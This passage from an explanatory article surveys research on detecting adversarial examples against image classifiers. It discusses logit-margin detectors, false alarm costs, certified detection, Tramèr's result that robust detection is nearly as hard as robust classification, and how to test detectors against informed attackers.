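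Zhang and colleagues also report how many rejections come with a formal certificate, which requires L′ to be large enough for each pair of original and attacked images. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the simpler detector's certified share was 76.4% for ordinary attacks and 9.0% for the informed one. A slower way of estimating L′ raised the 9.0% to 98.0%. But checking the condition requires the original image, which an operator doesn't have, so on ordinary networks the certificate applies only to experiments after the fact and guarantees nothing about the next input.

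### Fragile predictions, errors and tampering

Whether these false positives are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. Ngnawé and colleagues distinguish between finding fragile inputs, detecting attacks, and detecting wrong predictions. The table shows how a flag on an input with a small margin would count under each aim, assuming that the boundary really is close.

| Input near the boundary | Aim: find fragile predictions | Aim: catch errors | Aim: identify tampering |
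|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct label | Success | False alarm | False alarm |
| Clean, wrong label | Success | Success | False alarm |
| Attacked, wrong label | Success | Success | Success |

A small logit margin is direct evidence that a prediction is fragile, as long as the margin tracks the input's distance from the decision boundary. It is weaker evidence that the prediction is wrong, because a fragile input can lie on either side of the boundary. Still, near-ties are wrong much more often than confident predictions, which is why the MSP did well at finding errors in Kalita and Singh's tests.

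To identify tampering, a detector needs a measurement that differs between attacked and clean inputs at the same distance from the boundary. Yousefzadeh (2022) proposes a candidate in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, using a CIFAR-10 network whose last hidden layer has 64 features. In that layer, ambiguous images and adversarial images both lie close to decision boundaries, so boundary distance alone would not separate them. He therefore also measured the distance to the convex hull of the training set, the set of all weighted averages of the training images' features. Ambiguous images were far from the hull, while the DeepFool and PGD attacks moved images towards it. A small margin might therefore be more suspicious when the image is close to the hull than when it is far away. Confirming this would require comparing ambiguous and attacked images at equal boundary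 distances, and testing whether an attacker can easily control the distance to the hull.

The aim also determines how to test a detector. A tool meant to flag fragile predictions should be tested on both fragile and robust inputs, and one meant to flag errors should be tested on both right and wrong predictions. If the only test compares clean images with attacks that stop early, a detector built for any of these aims may score well, and the result won't show which job it can do.

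### The cost in rejected clean inputs

If attacks are rare, even a perfect detection rate can leave operators with mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them attacked. At the 29.5% false positive rate from the CIFAR-10 table, a detector that catches all ten also rejects about 2,950 clean images. At 3.6%, it still rejects about 360 clean images, or 36 for every attacked one.

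Zhang and colleagues accept this trade-off because a rejected input can go to a fallback, such as a human moderator, a second identity check or a safe stop for a self-driving car. Some of these fallbacks are much more disruptive than others. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 3.6% averages about one rejection every second. Human moderators can handle rejections at that rate more easily than a car can.

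Robust training moves clean images away from the boundary, so a detector of fragile predictions rejects fewer correctly labelled images, but it still rejects many. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested labelled 92.2% of images correctly, and 67.7% stayed correct under attacks of up to 8/255. About 24.5% of images were therefore labelled correctly but fragile. A perfect detector of fragile predictions would reject all of them, and no better threshold can avoid this, because the network's boundary is close to those images.

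An operator who wants to catch errors might accept some of these rejections, but they don't help an operator who only wants to detect tampering, unless catching the attacked inputs justifies the extra checks.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit that applies whatever signal a detector uses, so replacing the margin with a better signal may not avoid this problem. He counts a classifier with a detector as robust on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error, so a detector can't qualify as robust by rejecting everything.

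From any such system, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the distance:

1. Run the system on the input and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for any point that it accepts, and return that point's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search will certainly find an accepted point, because the clean image lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the system accepts it. Any accepted point within ε/2 of the altered image is within ε of the clean one, so the system must label it correctly. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every image altered by at most ε/2.

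The reverse construction is a margin rule. It starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejects every input that lies within ε/2 of a point the classifier labels differently. If the rule accepted an attacked input within ε of the original and the label was wrong, the point halfway back to the original would have the same wrong label. But that point is within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right. So rejecting inputs close to the boundary gives robust detection if the classifier is already robust and the distance can be computed. The resulting system accepts and correctly labels only the clean inputs that the classifier labels robustly at ε/2.

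Searching for an accepted point is intractable for deep networks, so the first construction doesn't produce a practical classifier. It provides a plausibility check instead. Tramèr took the published error rates of 14 detectors, calculated the robust accuracy they implied, and compared it with the best robust classifiers of the time at half the budget. In 12 cases, the detector's results implied a far more robust classifier than any known. Six of the 14 are already familiar:

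| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy implied (%) | Best classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ₂ 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81 | 59 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | at least 66 | 79 |
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, ℓ₂ 1.0 | at least 67 | 54 |
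| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26/255 per pixel | at least 7 | 5 |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison therefore shows that the results are implausible as claims about *all* attacks within the budget, not that the measurements were wrong. Later attacks did break several of the detectors. However, passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The detector from *The Odds are Odd* is one of the two that passed, and Hosseini and colleagues still found adversarial examples that it flagged less often than clean images.

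The argument is weakest on computation, because an enormously slow classifier might be more robust than any practical one, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and that his construction needs no extra data. He presents this as current evidence, not proof. Results with formal guarantees fit his view. The best certified classifier he considers was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

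The 100% detection rates on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also less impressive by his measure. At an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, the simpler detector of Zhang and colleagues accepted only 7.3% of clean images, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 7.3%.

### Matched comparisons and informed attackers

Comparing attacked and clean inputs at equal margins shows what a detector responds to, while testing it against an attacker who knows how it works shows how often it can be evaded. A good result on one test doesn't predict a good result on the other.

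The certified rule on SortNet uses only the logit margin, so its AUROC must be 0.5 when margins are exactly equal, and it fails the matched comparison completely. Yet no attack within the budget can evade it. Its false alarms might still be a reason to reject it, but rejecting it because of the matched result would discard the only detector here with a full guarantee.

The opposite can happen with a detector of pixel noise, which might separate attacked from clean images at every margin and still miss an attack that leaves smoother changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* surveyed ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. A matched comparison can show that the attacks it uses leave a trace, but not that every successful attack must.

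An informed attacker's success in evading a detector also doesn't show why the detector worked before. The attacker may have raised the margin, removed some other trace, or done both. To find out, researchers can record the margins of the examples that evaded detection and test the margin-only baseline on them. If the baseline still catches most of them, a larger margin can't explain why the detector missed them. If the baseline misses them too, a further attack that keeps the margin small while removing the other traces would help separate the explanations.
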